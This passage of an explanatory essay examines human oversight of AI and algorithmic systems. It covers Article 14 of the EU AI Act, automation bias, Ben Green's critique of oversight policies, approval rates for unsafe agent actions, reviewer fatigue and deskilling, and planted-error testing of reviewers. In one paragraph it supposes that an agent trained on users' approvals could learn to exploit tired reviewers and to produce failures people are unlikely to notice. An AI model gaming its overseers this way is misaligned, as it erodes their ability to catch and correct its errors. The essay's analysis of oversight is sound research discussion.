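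| She can stop it | Disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely | The auditor already has the invoices |

The wording of Article 14 is weakest on attention, because people can know about automation bias and still show it, as the doctors in Pakistan did after 20 hours of training. It goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, generally requiring two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. In the flight experiment, crews of two did no better than students alone, but they shared the monitoring. Two people who must each reach a judgement can less easily leave the work to each other.

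The article requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't specify what share of errors those people must catch. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect. Worse, in Green's view, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit its case to public review.

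Catching some errors is better than catching none if an agency would use an algorithm anyway, but the agency may adopt it only because it expects staff to catch the errors. Suppose an agency will tolerate 20 wrong benefit decisions in 1,000. An algorithm makes 50, and the agency assumes that its staff will catch 70% of them, leaving 15. If they catch only 20%, 40 errors remain, and the agency has adopted an algorithm that it would have rejected had it known the real catch rate.

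Hossain and colleagues' results offer a better answer to Green. People approved 55% of unsafe actions with one screen and 24% with another, so how well they oversee a system depends partly on what it shows them. This counts against the claim that people cannot oversee these systems. It also supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency would have to test its own staff to know which figure applied to them.

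### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

A reviewer who does well in a test may tire during long sessions and do worse after a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare occasions when they must take over.

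Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. A company might train its agent on users' approvals. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so the agent would learn to produce more of them, and users would become less careful. It might even learn which failures people are unlikely to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents demand more of people and are changing faster than people can adapt. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that these would not cure exhaustion. They also note that current safety rules rely on oversight, which some people expect well-aligned systems to make unnecessary. Training systems on people's preferences would not remove the need for oversight, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them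 less sceptical.

The evidence that oversight wears people down is weaker than the argument makes it appear. Some of it comes from users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors could have other causes. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when tiredness could not explain much. Loss of skill may become a serious problem later, but many approval requests already fail even when the people answering them have not had time to lose skill.

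Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and having them regularly practise the work unaided. They also recommend breaks, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. They did not test these measures. Regular practice need not reduce performance much. In the 1999 flight experiment, the aid helped students handle five more events in every 100, so working without it in one session out of five would have meant handling one fewer event in every 100. Nobody has established how much practice would keep a doctor or programmer able to catch a system's errors.

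Employers could test reviewers by planting known errors among the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues also suggest. Planted errors would give reviewers a reason to keep reading, because more of the requests would deserve refusal. But an employer needs many of them to judge one person fairly. A reviewer who catches six out of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for other purposes. A hospital could limit these risks by reporting results only for a whole ward, which would also give it enough planted errors for a useful estimate.
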